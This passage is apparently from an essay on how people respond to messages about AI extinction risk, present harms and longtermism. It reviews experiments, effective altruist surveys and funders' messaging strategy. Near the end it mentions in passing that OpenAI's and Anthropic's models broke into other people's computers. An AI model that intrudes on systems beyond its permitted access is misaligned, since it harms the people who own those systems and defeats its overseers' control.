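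This is bad news for Ruth as well as Ana. Extinction would kill people alive today, including every voter's children, but a message about it still moved people less than one about losing their jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of their own death and struggle to relate to dangers they have never experienced. The first explanation doesn't fit their results very well, because weapons of mass destruction also kill people, and participants in focus groups discussing children kept mentioning teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots. Lack of experience seems more plausible, since nobody has lived through an AI takeover, while most people know someone who has lost a job.

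The method shows only which messages people prefer, so even the most popular ones might not produce many petitions. In focus groups, people who worried about their jobs often thought it was up to them to retrain, and rarely connected the problem with politics. Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public and hope that concern about everyday harms will create demand for rules that also reduce the larger risks. But a parent who is frightened of chatbots might be satisfied with an age limit, which would do nothing to stop an AI from seizing power.

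### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics in AI ethics think talk of extinction persuades people too easily. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, argue that such talk makes biased algorithms, misinformation and lost privacy look trivial and steers money towards philosophers who study future threats. They blame longtermism and effective altruism, which they also consider too uncritical of existing political and economic institutions. They want ethicists to start with the power of the big AI companies and to work with the people those companies already harm.

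Others think such talk discredits the people who engage in it. *Big bang, low bar*, which objects to this kind of dismissal, cites a *Nature* editorial that called stories about existential risk fearmongering. It also cites a *Washington Post* article whose sources said the claims "sound closer to a religion than research".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, used three experiments to test the charge that such narratives distract people. The experiments had 10,800 participants in total, most of them American and the rest British. Some read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read headlines about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated various dangers.

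The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, people who had read them also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms. The second experiment gave the critics some support, because similar headlines lowered people's ratings of how serious the effects of present harms would be by 0.4 points out of ten. But this drop could have been chance, and it didn't recur in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

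This is good evidence that a reader can worry about both. It doesn't answer the complaint about money, because a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose between a study of biased hiring programs and a study of AI takeovers. Newspapers have limited space too. Five headlines also can't show what years of such coverage might do.

### Fear or hope

Seth Herd, who writes about AI risk, thinks arguments about the distant future are useless with most audiences. In *Humanity isn't remotely longtermist* (2024), he says that people usually barely care about what might happen even twenty years from now. He has noticed that people often begin by saying AI wouldn't kill anyone, but turn out to mean that they don't expect advanced AI in their lifetimes. He therefore suggests first discussing when advanced AI might arrive. His evidence comes from his own conversations and from watching politics and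 business, but his advice fits the low ratings for longtermism and Alexander's preference for talking about existential risk.

A commenter replied that people are indifferent because the future sounds empty and vague, and that they might care much more if someone described a wonderful future in detail and explained how it depended on decisions made now. Reading about a happy future did make British participants in Schubert and colleagues' experiment much more likely to see extinction as uniquely bad. But they only had to imagine that future, whereas a campaigner would have to convince people that it could happen.

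Herd agreed that vivid futures can persuade, but found them hard to describe. When he told people they might no longer have to work, they worried about how they would fill their time. When he mentioned much longer lives, they wondered how much longer they would want to live, though old people never did. His experience may partly explain why Bostrom's promise of an extra 1,400 years doesn't excite everyone.

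The commenter on Alexander's essay who thought that hope protects people from burnout, a psychology professor, also thought it could attract a wider audience. Many religious people already think about an endless future because they believe in an afterlife. They may not find extinction especially frightening, but some might want to protect a future in which many more souls could reach heaven. He warned that a galaxy run by machines might appeal to science fiction fans but horrify conservatives and believers, so he wanted the future to sound familiar enough to be worth fighting for. These were hunches, and he called for research on them.

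MacAskill also thinks people should try several framings and see which ones work. In his reply to Alexander, he said that longtermism and existential risk had done about equally well in earlier message tests. Another reader pointed out that two of the three most successful messages were mainly about risk. MacAskill worries that people recruited by fear for their own lives might later move on, but this concern applies to other messages too. For example, a campaign about jobs could recruit many people who would leave once the government had protected their jobs.

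### What researchers and funders believe

The effective altruists in Schubert and colleagues' study had all named existential risk as their most important cause. Without any prompt, 24 of the 28 who answered the question thought that going from 80% of people dying to everyone dying was worse than going from no deaths to 80%. This suggests that the loss of the future motivates many people in this group, but the sample was tiny, and people may have learned to think this way after joining. The other four put existential risk first even though they didn't see extinction as uniquely bad.

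Later surveys differ on how much support longtermism has in the wider movement. In 2024 the company AE Studio surveyed about 250 active effective altruists and 125 alignment researchers. According to its *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, only about 25% of the effective altruists thought longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus, while about 45% disagreed. They had expected far more of their peers to support this view. They also rated AI risk as a less promising cause than global health or animal welfare.

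Rethink Priorities, which runs larger surveys of effective altruists, disputed this picture in the discussion under *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. Among more than 500 employees of effective altruist organisations, AI risk and biosecurity were the top priorities. When it asked whether our impact on the very long-term future is "the most important consideration" in doing good, more people agreed than disagreed, and the answers formed two clusters. Rethink Priorities concluded that the movement is divided, and that its most involved members give more priority to longtermist causes.

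Rethink Priorities' survey is better evidence than AE Studio's of what active effective altruists would fund. Rethink Priorities asked which causes should get priority, while AE Studio asked how promising each cause was, and someone can call every cause promising. AE Studio's sample of effective altruists also excluded anyone doing technical alignment research, the people most likely to rate AI risk highly.

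But neither result shows why people choose AI safety. Rethink Priorities uses "longtermist" only as shorthand for a group of causes, and says that people may instead be divided by what kind of evidence they trust. For example, such a survey would count Nanda as supporting a longtermist cause, even though he has doubts about total utilitarianism.

AE Studio's survey results are only indirect evidence of alignment researchers' motives. The researchers valued compassion less than the effective altruists did, and roughly two-thirds supported pausing or slowing AI development. Most didn't expect human-level AI within five years, but most were also under 30, so they could expect to be alive and have families to protect even if it took another thirty years. Their answers are therefore compatible with Ruth's motive as well as Ana's.

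There is more evidence of how funders want to recruit people than of what moves funders themselves. In *EA and longtermism not a crux for saving the world*, the grantmaker Claire Zabel asked people who recruit others to work on existential risk to talk more about that risk and the arrival of transformative technology, and less about effective altruism and longtermism. She complained that colleagues were using "increasingly awkward and convoluted" language to keep calling their allies longtermists.

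Her employer, Open Philanthropy, also paid for research on the question. Its *Rethink Priorities Effective Altruism Brand Strategy Research* describes an $88,240 grant for experiments on how the public responds to different branding of effective altruism and longtermism. Open Philanthropy placed the grant in a programme called Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building, a name that would suit both Ruth and Ana.

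### Reasons given in public

In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gives no reason why extinction would be bad, so Ana, Ruth and Samir could all sign it. This probably helped it attract so many prominent signatories.

The warnings from Coxon, Hubinger and Hinton in September 2026 were about the next ten years, so people who hear them are likely to think first of their own lives and families. OpenAI and Anthropic explained their models' break-ins as failures of security and training. Someone who gives future generations no weight could accept both the warnings and the explanations.

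But people choose which reasons to give based on their audience. A company whose models have broken into someone else's computers has to reassure customers and regulators, and discussing life in other galaxies wouldn't help. A researcher quoted briefly in a newspaper will probably give the reasons that most readers can understand. Anonymous surveys are better evidence of motive because respondents have less reason to please anyone, though they may not know what motivates them.

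Research on messaging makes public statements even harder to interpret. If longtermists follow Herd's and Zabel's advice, they will talk about dangers in the next few years whatever their deepest reasons are. They needn't be dishonest, since most of them also want people alive today to survive. Ana could sincerely tell the parliamentary committee that she was worried about its members' children, and the members couldn't know that she was thinking mainly about trillions of future people.
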